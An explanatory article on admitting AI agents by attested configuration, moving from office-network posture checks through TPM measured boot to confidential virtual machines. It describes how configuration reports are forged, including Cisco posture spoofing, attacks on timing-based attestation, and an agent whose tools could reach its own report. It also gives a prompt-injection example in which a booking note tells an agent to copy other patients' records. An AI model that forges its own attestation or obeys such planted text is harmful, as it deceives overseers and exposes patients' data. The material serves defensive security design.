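# Admitting AI systems on the basis of attested configuration, and how attestations are forged

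## How an admission gate based on reported configuration works

An admission gate is a check that grants access to a network, task, tool or secret only to systems whose reported configuration meets a policy. Companies have long used such gates on office networks, where a laptop without current security patches is allowed to reach only the update server. Standards groups and researchers now propose them for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan tasks and call outside tools to carry them out. Systems report their configuration through remote attestation, in which one machine gives another evidence of the hardware and software it is running.

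Suppose a hospital's records service holds appointment histories and patient notes, and an outside company wants its scheduling agent to look up free slots and book patients into them. The hospital will admit the agent only if its model, system prompt, list of tools and safety filter are all approved. The system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before any conversation, and the safety filter is a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs.

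The hospital is invented, but it closely resembles existing examples. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes among its opening examples a healthcare system that refuses to send electronic records to a machine not known to be in a good state. A draft specification by Messous (2026) describes a company's AI agent that attests the identity of its model and its data retention policy before it reaches a protected interface. The draft leaves prompts and tools as possible later additions.

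### From request to access

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, issued the RATS document (RFC 9334) as an informational text and not as a standard, so it prescribes no message format. Its value is its vocabulary, which later drafts about AI agents reuse. The attester is the system that reports on its own state, which here is the scheduling company's machine with the agent on it. The verifier checks the report. The relying party acts on the outcome, and here that is the records service.

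An admission then runs roughly like this:

1. The agent asks the records service for access. Until it hears otherwise, the service treats the agent as non-compliant.
2. The verifier issues a challenge containing a nonce, a fresh random number, so that an old report will not do.
3. The attester gathers claims about its model, prompt, tools and filter, adds the nonce and signs the whole. This signed bundle is the evidence.
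4. The verifier appraises the evidence. It checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the claims with what an approved configuration should look like.
5. The verifier signs a verdict, which may be a bare yes or no or a fuller list of findings.
6. The records service applies its own policy to the verdict and grants access, grants part of it, or refuses.

To appraise the report, the verifier needs reference values and endorsements from third parties. Reference values are the measurements that an approved configuration should produce. The model's developer might supply the value for the model, and the hospital's security staff might supply the one for the system prompt. Endorsements are statements by a manufacturer, typically the hardware maker, that the device can take measurements and sign them reliably. Without an endorsement, the verifier has no reason to trust the device that signed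 the report.

Birkholz and colleagues also separate the verifier's policy from the relying party's. The verifier's policy sets the conditions for accepting evidence. A measurement may have to equal one reference value, fall within a range, or belong to an approved set, so the hospital could accept any of three model versions. The records service's policy determines what an agent may do as a result, and might let one with last month's filter see free slots but not patient notes.

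The messages can travel by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed verdict and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for the verdict. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), an IETF working group draft, recommends the background check where freshness matters most and the passport where the relying party may be unable to reach the verifier or must handle many connections. The background check also reduces privacy, because an outside firm acting as verifier would learn which agents the hospital deals with, and when.

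Birkholz and colleagues illustrate admission with a device joining a network. The device is the attester, and the router, switch or access point is the relying party. The operator wants to give full access only to devices that meet some definition of hygiene, so that a compromised machine cannot get in and harm the rest. This idea was established before anyone applied it to AI. *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an earlier industry project, Trusted Network Connect, whose specifications let administrators enforce such policies. The same structure applies when an agent requests access to a records service, but the list of things to measure changes a good deal.

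Attestation is useful only if someone acts on the verifier's verdict. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs its results where no one looks.

### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A model's files can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and the hospital doesn't want to receive them, so the attester sends a hash instead. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a single byte or a multi-gigabyte file, and changing one bit of the input gives a radically different output, as IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains. One of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* compares the hash to a fingerprint of the file. A hash identifies a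 file reliably only if nobody can, in practice, find an input that produces a chosen hash, or two different inputs that produce the same one.

To check whether data have changed, someone first computes a hash, H1, of the original data and stores it. The checker later computes a hash, H2, of the data in hand. If H1 = H2, the data have not changed. For the hospital, H1 is the reference value for the approved system prompt, and H2 is the attester's hash of the prompt it has loaded. Any edit to the prompt makes the check fail, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or deletes a safety rule, and the hashes don't show which edit occurred.

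A hash is also easy to copy, so anyone who knows the approved value can send it, whatever they are running. The verifier therefore needs to know where the report came from, which a digital signature can show. In the scheme described in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has two mathematically related keys, a private one that only the signer holds and a public one that anyone may have. The signer hashes the message and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made from this message with the matching private key. If a single character of the report changes on the way, the check fails. The scheme is secure only if the private key stays secret. Even then, a valid signature doesn't show that the report is true, because a signer can sign a false statement.

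The verifier still has to decide whose public key it is looking at. The key might belong to a genuine chip or to a program that somebody at the scheduling company wrote. A certificate, which is a signed statement by one party that a given public key belongs to a given name or device, helps the verifier decide. Suppose the chip maker's main key signs a certificate for a factory's key, and the factory's key signs one for the chip. The verifier starts from the chip's certificate and checks each signature with the key above it until it reaches a key that it already stores and trusts. Engineers call that last key a trust anchor and the whole sequence a certificate chain. The verifier must also check that no issuer has revoked a certificate in the chain. In the terms of Birkholz and colleagues, a maker's certificate for a key whose private half exists only inside the device is an endorsement.

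### Identity, configuration and behaviour

The certificates used in ordinary web security tie a public key to a name, such as the address of a website, but carry no information about the software behind that name. If an intruder takes over a server, the server will still present a valid certificate, and its peers will still accept it. Mihalcea describes this as the distinction between "who" the other party is and "what it is".

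An experiment by Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, shows the difference between checking an agent's identity and checking its configuration. They simulated a federation of organisations whose agents call on one another, and switched on protections one layer at a time. In one attack, they replaced an agent's approved model with another but left its key and certificate unchanged. Identity and certificate checks stopped none of these attempts, while comparing the running model with the approved one stopped all of them. The perfect result was almost guaranteed by the experiment's design, because the check examined exactly what the attack altered and ran inside the same program as everything else, where no adversary could falsify its input. The failure of the identity and certificate checks is the more useful result. The agent's behaviour didn't reveal the swap either,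 because the substitute model did the job it was given.

Checking configuration without checking identity is no better. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a company may want to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Likewise, a stranger could install the approved model, prompt, tools and filter on suitable hardware and match every reference value the hospital holds. The hospital would have no contract with that stranger and nobody to call when something went wrong.

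How an agent's identity should relate to its configuration is unsettled. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper, asks whether an agent's identity should depend on specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce that. Including the model in the identity means that every upgrade creates a new agent that needs new credentials, while leaving it out lets an agent keep its identity even when its model is replaced. An earlier version of Mihalcea's draft from the IETF working group notes that an agent's model, enabled tools and prompt can change without any change to the installed program, and usually do so more often than the underlying platform.

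The hospital cares about how an agent will behave inside the records service, but at admission that behaviour hasn't happened yet. The gate can check at most what the agent did in the past. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) sketches one way to do this, which joins signed records of what an agent did, on whose authority and with what outcome, to hardware evidence about the platform. For the coming session, the gate uses the agent's configuration as a proxy for its behaviour.

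### Who might lie

Whether a false report can get through depends on who can write one. For this reason, Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into an attesting environment, which takes and signs the measurements, and a target environment, which is measured. The target must not be able to tamper with the attesting environment or reach the signing key. Any system that sends a false report about its own configuration is called a lying endpoint, and several parties can turn the hospital's scheduling agent into one.

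A careless operator can cause a false report without meaning to. The scheduling company controls the deployment, the updates and the settings that a simple reporting program reads. If an engineer switches to a newer model and forgets to update the settings file, the program will report the old model to the hospital.

A dishonest operator can deliberately change the same things, and it also controls the administrator accounts and the physical machine. It may want to save money with a cheaper model, or to drop a filter that keeps blocking its customers. It can rewrite any reporting program that runs as ordinary software. Birkholz and colleagues therefore say that in many cases a device's owner must be unable to modify the attesting environment or extract its keys, and they add that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible. This is the main argument for trusted execution environments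 (TEEs), which are protected parts of a processor that can attest to what runs inside them, and for quotes, which are sets of measurements signed with a key protected by the hardware.

An intruder on the host has whatever privileges the break-in yielded, often including the operator's valid credentials, but usually has no physical access to the machine. The software that Nguyen and Husain released is vulnerable to such an intruder because it relies on reports from the calling agent's own host. They state that it cannot independently detect false reports from a compromised host. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a vulnerability can also make a device misreport its own state. An operator who relies on those reports to find machines that need repair may therefore miss some of them.

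The AI system controls its own output and anything its tools can reach. If the hospital only asks the agent which model it is running, the agent writes the report. If one of its tools can run commands on the host, the agent has some of the powers an intruder would have, even if it never uses them. If separate hardware measures the configuration and no tool can reach that hardware, the agent cannot influence the report and controls only what it does after admission.

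The hospital also depends on people outside the scheduling company. Attackers who compromise the factory process that puts keys into chips can forge evidence. Someone who can edit the verifier's reference values can add their own configuration to the approved list without forging anything.

### The two conditions for a useful gate

The gate protects patients only if the report is true and a true report predicts acceptable conduct.

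Whether a report is accurate depends on who produced it and how old it is. Evidence collected when a connection opens describes the machine's state only at that moment, but the connection may stay open for hours. Mihalcea therefore asks for fresh evidence before an AI agent takes a high-impact action, such as starting a payment, and concedes that frequent checks shorten the period of exposure but don't eliminate it.

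Predicting an agent's behavior from its configuration depends on work done before the agent asks for access. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit. The hospital's reference value for the safety filter is therefore only as informative as the testing that led the hospital to approve that filter. If nobody tested it, a match shows only that the agent is running the same unexamined program as last time.

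Even a well-tested agent can be misled by text that strangers write. For example, a booking note might contain an instruction to copy out other patients' records. The agent may obey the note even when the model, prompt, tools and filter all match their reference values and the report is true. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, 52 per cent of these attacks failed both before and after the configuration check was turned on.

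## Reports written by the system's own software

In the 2000s, a company could buy an admission gate for its office network that relied on a program installed on every laptop. The program reported whether the operating system had its latest patches, whether the antivirus software was running with current virus signatures, and whether the firewall was on. Network engineers call this kind of information a machine's posture. A server used the report to set how much of the network the laptop could reach.

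*Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA)* (Sangster, Khosravi and colleagues, 2008) names three architectures of this kind: Cisco's Network Admission Control, Microsoft's Network Access Protection, and the Trusted Computing Group's Trusted Network Connect. Cisco's product worked only with Cisco's own routers, switches and other network equipment. Microsoft included its client in Windows Vista and a late update to Windows XP. Trusted Network Connect, which dates from 2005, was an open standard meant to let equipment from different vendors work together. The three architectures didn't work together well enough in practice, so an IETF working group set out to write common protocols for them.

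### One login, step by step

The fullest account of how Cisco's gate worked comes from two people who were trying to break it. Thumann and Röcher (2007), in *NAC@ACK*, set up a test network in which employees connect to the office from home over a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link across the Internet. A router stands between the office network and a protected core that holds the important servers. When an employee tries to open a file on one of those servers, the login goes like this:

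1. The laptop sends a packet towards the core. The router intercepts it and asks the laptop for its posture.
2. The Cisco Trust Agent, which is the client program on the laptop, opens an encrypted tunnel through the router to Cisco's policy server. The server proves its identity with a certificate. The laptop offers no proof of its own.
3. The Trust Agent gathers the posture from plug-ins. One reads the operating system's version and the installed patches. Another, written by the antivirus maker, supplies the date of the virus signatures and whether protection is switched on.
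4. The Trust Agent sends all this through the tunnel as a list of named values.
5. The policy server compares the values with the company's policy and gives each application one of six grades, among them "healthy", "quarantine" and "infected". The laptop as a whole gets whichever of those grades allows the least access.
6. The server sends the matching restrictions to the router, which applies them. A message can pop up on the laptop to tell the employee the result.

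Microsoft's product worked in much the same way but used different names. According to Microsoft's *NAP Client Architecture*, a "health agent" for an antivirus program writes a statement of health that gives the software's state, version and last signature update, and another program on the laptop bundles the statements from all the agents. Each agent has a matching validator on the server. Microsoft's *NAP Client Computers* explains that the validator sends back instructions when something is wrong, so that the laptop can repair itself. Microsoft's *Network Access Protection* lists ongoing monitoring among the product's key processes, so checks continued after admission.

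The roles match those in the network example of Birkholz and colleagues, with Cisco's policy server as the verifier. But the laptop has no protected part that measures the rest, and no key that only such a part could use. The tunnel prevents outsiders from reading or changing the report on its way to the server, but it doesn't prevent the program at the laptop's end from sending false values. One of Thumann and Röcher's test policies classified a machine as healthy if it ran Windows XP and had a particular name, and the policy server received both values from the laptop.

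### The 2007 demonstration

Thumann and Röcher presented their attack at the Black Hat Europe security conference on 30 March 2007. In posture spoofing, as they called it, a client invents the values that the policy server requires. The attack exploits two weaknesses in the design.

Companies use these products because they don't yet trust the laptop, but most of the products relied on the laptop's own report to decide whether to trust it. Thumann and Röcher compare this to the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who declared that all Cretans are liars.

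The other weakness was Cisco's. In two of the product's three variants, the policy server granted access without authenticating the client. Thumann and Röcher compare this to accepting someone in a police shirt as an officer without asking for a badge. Layer 3 IP, the variant in the login above, placed the check at a router or VPN gateway, where a company could at least have the VPN itself require authentication. Layer 2 IP placed the check at a switch and left no way to add authentication. The third variant did authenticate the client, using IEEE 802.1X, a standard that requires a user or device to authenticate before the switch opens the port.

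An outsider, with no account and no working Cisco client, could spoof a posture in the two IP variants by using a substitute for Cisco's program, because the genuine program held no secret that an imitation would have needed. Thumann and Röcher knew of no way for an outsider to do this against the 802.1X variant. An insider, meaning a legitimate user who wants to get round a rule such as a ban on certain software, could spoof a posture in all three. Authentication therefore limited forgery to people the company already knew, but did not ensure that their reports were true.

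Thumann and Röcher judged that a skilled programmer could build the insider's version of the attack from Cisco's public documentation and the pair's own analysis. They thought the outsider's version would be harder but still feasible without much trouble. They had also concluded from the documentation that the policy server tells each client which values to send, which would help a forger. But when they observed the client running, it sent everything it had, including a list of patches that no rule in the test policy mentioned, and they admitted that this seemed to contradict their conclusion.

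Cisco (2007) replied on the day of the talk and confirmed that someone could simulate the client's side of the exchange and spoof posture information. It argued that this affected posture validation, not authentication, and described the Trust Agent as only a messenger. It said customers could authenticate users, and also devices through 802.1X, which would still keep out people without valid credentials.

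That is correct, and it answers the police-shirt complaint for any customer who turned authentication on, but it does not address insiders, who can already log in. A company that bought the product to keep unpatched laptops off its network already had passwords. It was paying for the posture check, and Cisco had just agreed that a client could fake its posture.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of software flaws, lists the problem as CVE-2007-1800. INCIBE's *CVE-2007-1800* (2007), the copy of the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates it to 2 April 2007 and rates its severity as high, at 7.5 out of 10. According to the entry, the policy server does not require authentication when the Trust Agent sends posture information, though the attack might be limited to authenticated users and devices. That limit is hard to reconcile with the two IP variants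 unless the customer authenticated people elsewhere, such as at the VPN.

Thumann and Röcher doubted that patching the client would be enough, because the fault was in the design. They suggested that Cisco make authentication mandatory and have the Trust Agent run only plug-ins with a valid signature. Customers could stop ordinary users from changing the client's files. The two researchers noted that file permissions don't stop someone from running a different client, although a local firewall might. All of these protections on the laptop require the machine to be administered by the company, not by the person who wants to lie.

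### What the standards bodies conceded

The IETF working group published its requirements in June 2008, with a Cisco employee among the five authors. Sangster and colleagues write that the network has to trust the endpoint, their word for any device that connects, to describe its own posture accurately. They exclude from the group's scope both endpoints that report falsely and malicious software that causes an otherwise accurate reporting program to give wrong answers. They state that, as a result, a machine may pass the assessment, join the network and endanger everything else on it.

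They also limit where such a check should be used. The best case is a company that owns both the network and the laptops, and whose employment contracts state what it may inspect. A contractor with a personal laptop who has agreed to follow the company's rules may also qualify, but a coffee shop that wants to inspect its customers' computers doesn't. The hospital's scheduling agent is most like the contractor's laptop, because its operator may have promised to comply but the hospital doesn't own the machine. Agent gates that accept the calling host's report on its own configuration therefore start from a weaker position than the office networks of 2008 did.

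Little had changed nine years later. *Endpoint Compliance Profile* (Haynes, Fitzgerald-McKay and Lorenzin, 2017), an IETF draft based on a Trusted Computing Group specification, states that its design does not attempt to solve the lying endpoint problem and that most available products don't either.

There is still a reasonable case for building the check. Sangster and colleagues say they aim to help cooperating endpoints, whose owners want to comply but have fallen behind. For example, a laptop left in a drawer for a month has missed its updates, and its owner may not know. Microsoft says its own product helps administrators keep computers healthy and was never designed to secure a network against malicious users. Haynes and colleagues describe the purpose as keeping healthy machines healthy. When someone announces a flaw in a program, an administrator can search the stored reports for every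 machine that has it and fix those first.

Suppose a company has 1,000 laptops, of which 60 lack a patch through neglect and 3 lack it because their users have blocked the update and spoof the report. The gate catches the 60 but admits the 3. Catching the 60 still prevents real harm, because some of them might otherwise have been infected, and then their reports could not be trusted either.

A failing report is therefore better evidence than a passing one. Hardly anyone forges a report to make a machine look worse, so a laptop that reports a missing patch almost certainly lacks it. A passing report could come from a healthy machine or from one that fakes its results, and the server can't tell which. These reports are adequate for an administrator who wants a list of machines to repair, but much less useful to someone deciding whether to hand over patient records, because that decision depends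 entirely on the passing reports.

Microsoft's description also warns that even when a computer's report of full compliance is true, Network Access Protection won't prevent its authorised user from uploading a malicious program to the network. Microsoft stopped offering the product with Windows 10.

The IETF did publish a sketch of what a better report would need. In *The Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA) Asokan Attack Analysis*, Salowey and Hanna (2012) mainly analyze a relay attack, in which a dirty machine passes off a clean machine's report as its own. They acknowledge that a simpler attack exists, because an endpoint can easily falsify the report of its own posture. Their remedy is an External Measurement Agent, which they define as hardware, software or firmware that is especially secure, hard to compromise and designed to report accurately on the endpoint's configuration.

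The agent exchanges messages with the part of the server that evaluates posture, and the laptop's ordinary reporting program only relays them. Besides the usual protection against forged and reused messages, the server needs a way to detect whether the laptop's own software has dropped part of the exchange, since that software could otherwise suppress an unfavorable finding. The messages don't need to be kept secret from the laptop.

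Birkholz and colleagues later drew essentially the same division, between the environment that measures and the environment being measured. Salowey and Hanna don't specify how to make the agent "especially secure". Their definition permits ordinary software, but that would be as easy to alter as Cisco's plug-ins were, so a separate piece of hardware is the obvious candidate.

### Timing the answer instead of trusting it

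Not every device has such hardware. A wireless sensor in a field may have a single cheap processor, and nobody can inspect thousands of them in person. Two schemes were designed to get a trustworthy report from ordinary processors by measuring how long the report took to arrive. SWATT, from 2004, was for embedded devices, small computers built into other equipment. *Pioneer*, from 2005, was for ordinary computers. Seshadri, Luk and colleagues ran it on an Intel Pentium IV Xeon processor and used it to build a detector for rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside an operating system.

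The verifier sends the device a random seed, which sets the order in which the device reads its memory. As it reads, the device computes a checksum, a short number that depends on the memory's contents. The verifier computes the correct checksum from the expected memory contents and accepts the device only if its answer matches and arrives on time. In Pioneer, the checksum covers the checking program itself. Once that small program has passed, the verifier can rely on it to measure and start other software.

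The deadline matters because an attacker who has altered part of the memory can still produce the right answer. The attacker can keep a copy of the original contents elsewhere and have their code read that copy whenever the checksum is due to read an altered location. But the seed makes the reading order unpredictable, so the code has to test before each read whether the location has been altered, and each test takes a little time.

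If the test adds δ seconds to every step and the checksum has *n* steps, the answer arrives *n*δ seconds late. A delay of one nanosecond is too small to notice by itself, but over 50 million steps it adds up to 50 milliseconds, which a verifier could detect on a link whose own delay varies by five milliseconds. The verifier can make *n* as large as necessary, but a larger *n* keeps the device busy for longer.

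The argument holds only if the verifier knows exactly which processor the device has and how fast it runs, because a faster chip could hide the delay. The checksum program must also be as fast as anyone can make it, because an attacker who wrote a faster version could use the time saved to run the extra tests. *Conqueror*, by Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, lists a checksum meant to be time-optimal as a feature of Pioneer.

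The device also has to do the work alone. If it can pass the seed to a faster computer nearby, that computer can return the right answer within the deadline, whatever the device is running. The method therefore works well when the verifier has a direct connection to the device, but poorly over the open Internet. A larger *n* can make up for an unsteady connection, but it can't rule out help from another computer.

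The hospital could rely on almost none of this. Its scheduling agent probably runs in a virtual machine on a rented cloud server, over a long network path. The agent's operator can also rent as many fast computers as it likes.

A virtual machine monitor is a program that runs beneath an operating system and presents it with simulated hardware. *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post published in the same month as the Pioneer conference paper, argued that VMware's commercial monitor proved the scheme could fail. According to the post, Seshadri and colleagues had considered this possibility but dismissed it on unfounded assumptions about how modern monitors behave. Martignoni and colleagues later listed attackers who use virtual machine monitors among those Pioneer didn't take into account.

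They also report that researchers had found ways to defeat Pioneer from inside the operating system. One way is to desynchronise the processor's translation lookaside buffers, small tables that record where each piece of memory is physically located. A processor may keep one table for reading data and another for fetching instructions. If the two disagree, the checksum can read a clean copy of the code while the processor executes an altered one. This attack doesn't need a test at every step, which would slow the answer down.

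The most systematic criticism dealt with small devices. In *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, Castelluccia and colleagues (2009) observed that existing schemes relied either on tight timing or on leaving no free space where malicious code could stay during the check. They found a general attack based on return-oriented programming, in which an attacker builds a malicious program out of fragments of the legitimate code already on the device. This is hard for a checksum of program memory to detect, because the fragments belong there and match their reference values.

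Their other general attack compressed the device's legitimate code, which made room for malicious code on a device that was supposed to be full. The device could still recover the original contents when the checksum needed them. Castelluccia and colleagues also described specific attacks on SWATT and on a related family of schemes, tested their work on commercially available sensors, and argued that the schemes would be difficult to repair. Other researchers have contested some of these findings. Designers still seem to face a heavy burden, because the verifier can trust an answer that arrives on time only if it knows that no quicker way of cheating exists, and a single successful attack would disprove that.

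Researchers have continued to develop software-based attestation for devices that can't easily get new hardware. *RealSWATT* (Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to embedded devices that have to meet real-time deadlines, where a long checksum could interrupt the device's job.

El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, two of whom were behind the 2009 attacks, concluded that software-only techniques lacked concrete security guarantees, while the security coprocessors of the day cost too much for the cheapest devices. They looked for the smallest hardware change that would make a report trustworthy.

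## How hardware measures a machine and signs the result

Since the 2000s, most business PCs have contained a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that accumulates measurements of what the computer loads and signs them. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, explain that the TPM's designers wanted a record of the computer's software kept outside main memory, because software can't reliably check itself. The designers also wanted to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so they made the chip passive. It responds to commands from the computer's software and never inspects memory or files by itself.

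If software supplies the measurements, malware could fake good ones. Measured boot avoids this problem by measuring each program before it runs.

### Measured boot

When a computer starts, a small piece of code loads the main firmware, the firmware loads the boot loader, and the boot loader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before running it, so even a malicious boot loader's hash is recorded before it runs.

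The TPM keeps this record in platform configuration registers, each the size of one hash. Software can't write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend the register, which makes the TPM compute

new value = H(old value || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end.

Suppose the approved firmware hashes to a3f1, the boot loader to 7c20 and the kernel to e95b. These values are invented and far shorter than real hashes. The register starts at 0000 when the computer is switched on.

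| Boot | First extend | Second extend | Third extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | H(0000 \|\| a3f1) = 51d8 | H(51d8 \|\| 7c20) = 0b6e | H(0b6e \|\| e95b) = c447 |
| Altered boot loader, hash 19fa | H(0000 \|\| a3f1) = 51d8 | H(51d8 \|\| 19fa) = 8e03 | H(8e03 \|\| e95b) = 2d90 |
| Boot loader and kernel swapped | H(0000 \|\| a3f1) = 51d8 | H(51d8 \|\| e95b) = f712 | H(f712 \|\| 7c20) = 6ab5 |

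In the second boot, the kernel is approved, but the register still ends at the wrong value because the third step's result is computed from the second's. In the third boot, all three programs are approved, but their order is wrong.

The altered boot loader could try to conceal itself, since it measures the kernel and can send the TPM any hash. But the register already holds 8e03, so the loader would need a value x for which H(8e03 || x) = c447. It could try all 65,536 possibilities if hashes had four characters, but a 256-bit hash would take around 2^256 attempts, which is infeasible. It can't delete its own entry either, because the extend calculation is one-way, as Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers*. Restarting the computer resets the register, but then the firmware measures the altered loader again.

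These measurements depend on a secure hash function. The older TPM 1.2 could use only SHA-1, which was designed so that finding two inputs with the same hash would take at least 2^80 attempts. By 2013, according to Osborn and Challener, the estimate had fallen to about 2^61.5. A dishonest supplier could use such a pair of inputs to get a harmless program approved and then ship a harmful one with the same hash. TPM 2.0 lets manufacturers replace the hash function without rewriting the whole specification.

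### The log, the quote and the certificate

A verifier that receives 2d90 instead of c447 can tell that something is different, but not what. To find out, it needs the event log, a list that the computer keeps as it starts. *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes how this works for routers, switches and firewalls. Each log entry gives a program's name, version and hash. A single register may combine dozens or even thousands of these hashes, so it is of little use without the log.

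The log is an ordinary file that malware can edit, so the verifier repeats the extend calculation with the hashes in the log and checks that the result matches the value in the register. If it matches, nobody has changed the log since the measurements went into the register, and the verifier can compare each entry with its reference value. It should treat every entry after one for a bad program as unreliable, because that program may have forged the later entries.

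A TPM has several registers, and by convention most come in pairs, one for code and one for that code's settings. Changing a firmware setting therefore doesn't change the register that covers the firmware's code.

The verifier still needs to know that the register values came from a real TPM. It sends a nonce, and the TPM hashes the register values together with the nonce and signs the result with its attestation key, producing a quote. Osborn and Challener note that the TPM reserves this key for attestation. If the key could sign anything, malware could write a false quote and have the TPM sign it.

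A certificate chain links the attestation key to a manufacturer's key that the verifier already trusts. According to Fedorkow and colleagues, manufacturers of network equipment install an identity certificate in each device at the factory and usually supply the reference values too. On personal computers, an intermediate authority can certify the attestation key instead, to protect privacy.

Fitzgerald-McKay had also worked on the 2017 draft that did not try to solve the lying endpoint problem. *RFC 9683* requires a solution and uses the TPM to provide it. An infected laptop can still send a false posture, but it can't produce a matching quote without defeating the TPM or the code that runs first.

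### The first code to run

The first piece of code to run can't be measured, because nothing runs before it. In the example, this is the code that hashed the firmware and got a3f1. An attacker who replaced it could send the TPM the three approved hashes in the right order and then load anything. The quote would be genuine and every log entry would match.

Engineers call this code the root of trust for measurement. According to Fedorkow and colleagues, if its first measurement is in doubt, so is the whole chain. Osborn and Challener say manufacturers should completely write-protect this code. The hospital would have to trust that the manufacturer did so, that the original code was sound, and that the TPM received what the code sent.

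Measured boot also doesn't stop altered software, such as a boot loader, from running. It only leaves a record for someone to find later. Secure Boot, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8, makes the firmware check the boot loader's signature and refuse to run it if the signature is invalid. Osborn and Challener consider measured boot much more comprehensive, but only Secure Boot can block an altered boot loader when nobody is checking quotes.

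Both deal mainly with start-up. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of a running system to other researchers. They also exclude virtual machines, and the hospital's scheduling agent probably runs on one. The cloud operator's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can normally read and change everything in that machine's memory. A TPM can record which hypervisor started, but it doesn't limit what the hypervisor does next.

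### Isolating software from the cloud operator

A trusted execution environment (TEE) adds that limit. The three best-known designs for servers are Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

SGX isolates part of one application in a protected region of memory, which Intel calls an enclave. As the enclave loads, the processor hashes its code, its data and where each piece is placed. The operating system runs outside the enclave and can't read it. *EnclaveX* (2026) favours this approach because isolating single components leaves attackers much less to attack than isolating a whole virtual machine does. However, developers usually have to divide their application into protected and unprotected parts.

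TDX and SEV-SNP isolate a confidential virtual machine, which contains a complete operating system and everything that runs on it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that existing applications can move into one without being split up. This suits language-model serving software, which is large and changes often. But any bug in the operating system is then inside the protected area.

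Intel calls a confidential virtual machine a trust domain. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes how a trust domain gets a quote. Software in the trust domain requests a report from the TDX module, Intel's program for managing these machines, and can include its own data, such as a nonce. The processor then computes a message authentication code, a short value that depends on a secret key, over the added data and the measurements of the trust domain's image and the TDX module.

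Only the same processor can check that code, so a remote verifier can't use it. The trust domain therefore passes the report through the untrusted host to a quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in an SGX enclave on the same server. The quoting enclave checks the code to detect whether the host changed the report, then signs the quote. TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, therefore relies on SGX to report on them.

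SEV-SNP assigns this work to a separate processor on the same chip. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that this secure processor starts before the main cores, creates a different memory encryption key for each virtual machine, and keeps those keys from the hypervisor. The hardware also keeps a table of who owns each page and checks it on memory accesses, because encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from replacing a new page of encrypted memory with an old one.

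The secure processor measures each page of the virtual machine as it loads it. It hashes together the current digest, the hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions, and the result becomes the new digest. This is the TPM's extend calculation with more inputs. Changing a single byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, gives a different final digest.

In a typical launch, the digest covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial files the kernel needs, its command line and the starting state of the processor. It doesn't cover files loaded from disk afterwards or code downloaded over the network. A model's weights and system prompt are usually loaded in one of these ways, so their hashes must get into the report another way. On TDX, software can extend runtime registers with these hashes after launch. On SEV-SNP, a small trusted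 program running at the highest of four privilege levels inside the virtual machine can provide a virtual TPM that is isolated from the operating system.

The AMD report is about a kilobyte. It includes the launch digest, the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip, 64 bytes that the virtual machine can set to any value, and a set of policy flags. One flag shows whether debugging is allowed, and a verifier should reject production machines that allow it.

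A report normally reveals an altered virtual machine only after the machine has started. The machine's owner can keep an altered version from starting by signing the expected digest in advance and supplying it at launch. If the measured digest doesn't match, the secure processor doesn't start the machine.

Asad and colleagues, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, acknowledge that customers must still trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and key management, and must trust whoever houses the server not to attack it physically. In a cloud, that is usually the company whose hypervisor the design treats as hostile.

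The server's location therefore matters, and an ordinary quote doesn't show it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the TDX quote with one from the cloud provider's virtual TPM and checking that both describe the same platform. The hospital could then at least tell a server in a known provider's data centre from one in somebody's garage.

### Why AMD's signing key changes with the firmware

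Old firmware is useful to attackers because its bugs are public. Suppose version 7 of AMD's firmware has a flaw that lets an attacker steal the key used to sign reports, and version 8 fixes it. If both versions used the same key, a dishonest cloud operator could reinstall version 7, steal the key and sign false reports that the machine is running version 8.

An AMD chip computes its signing key from its firmware version numbers and secrets fused into it at the factory, so each version has a different key. Because the calculation uses a one-way function, someone who steals the version 7 key can't work out the version 8 key. An operator can still write "version 8" in a report signed with the stolen key, but AMD's certificate for that key lists version 7.

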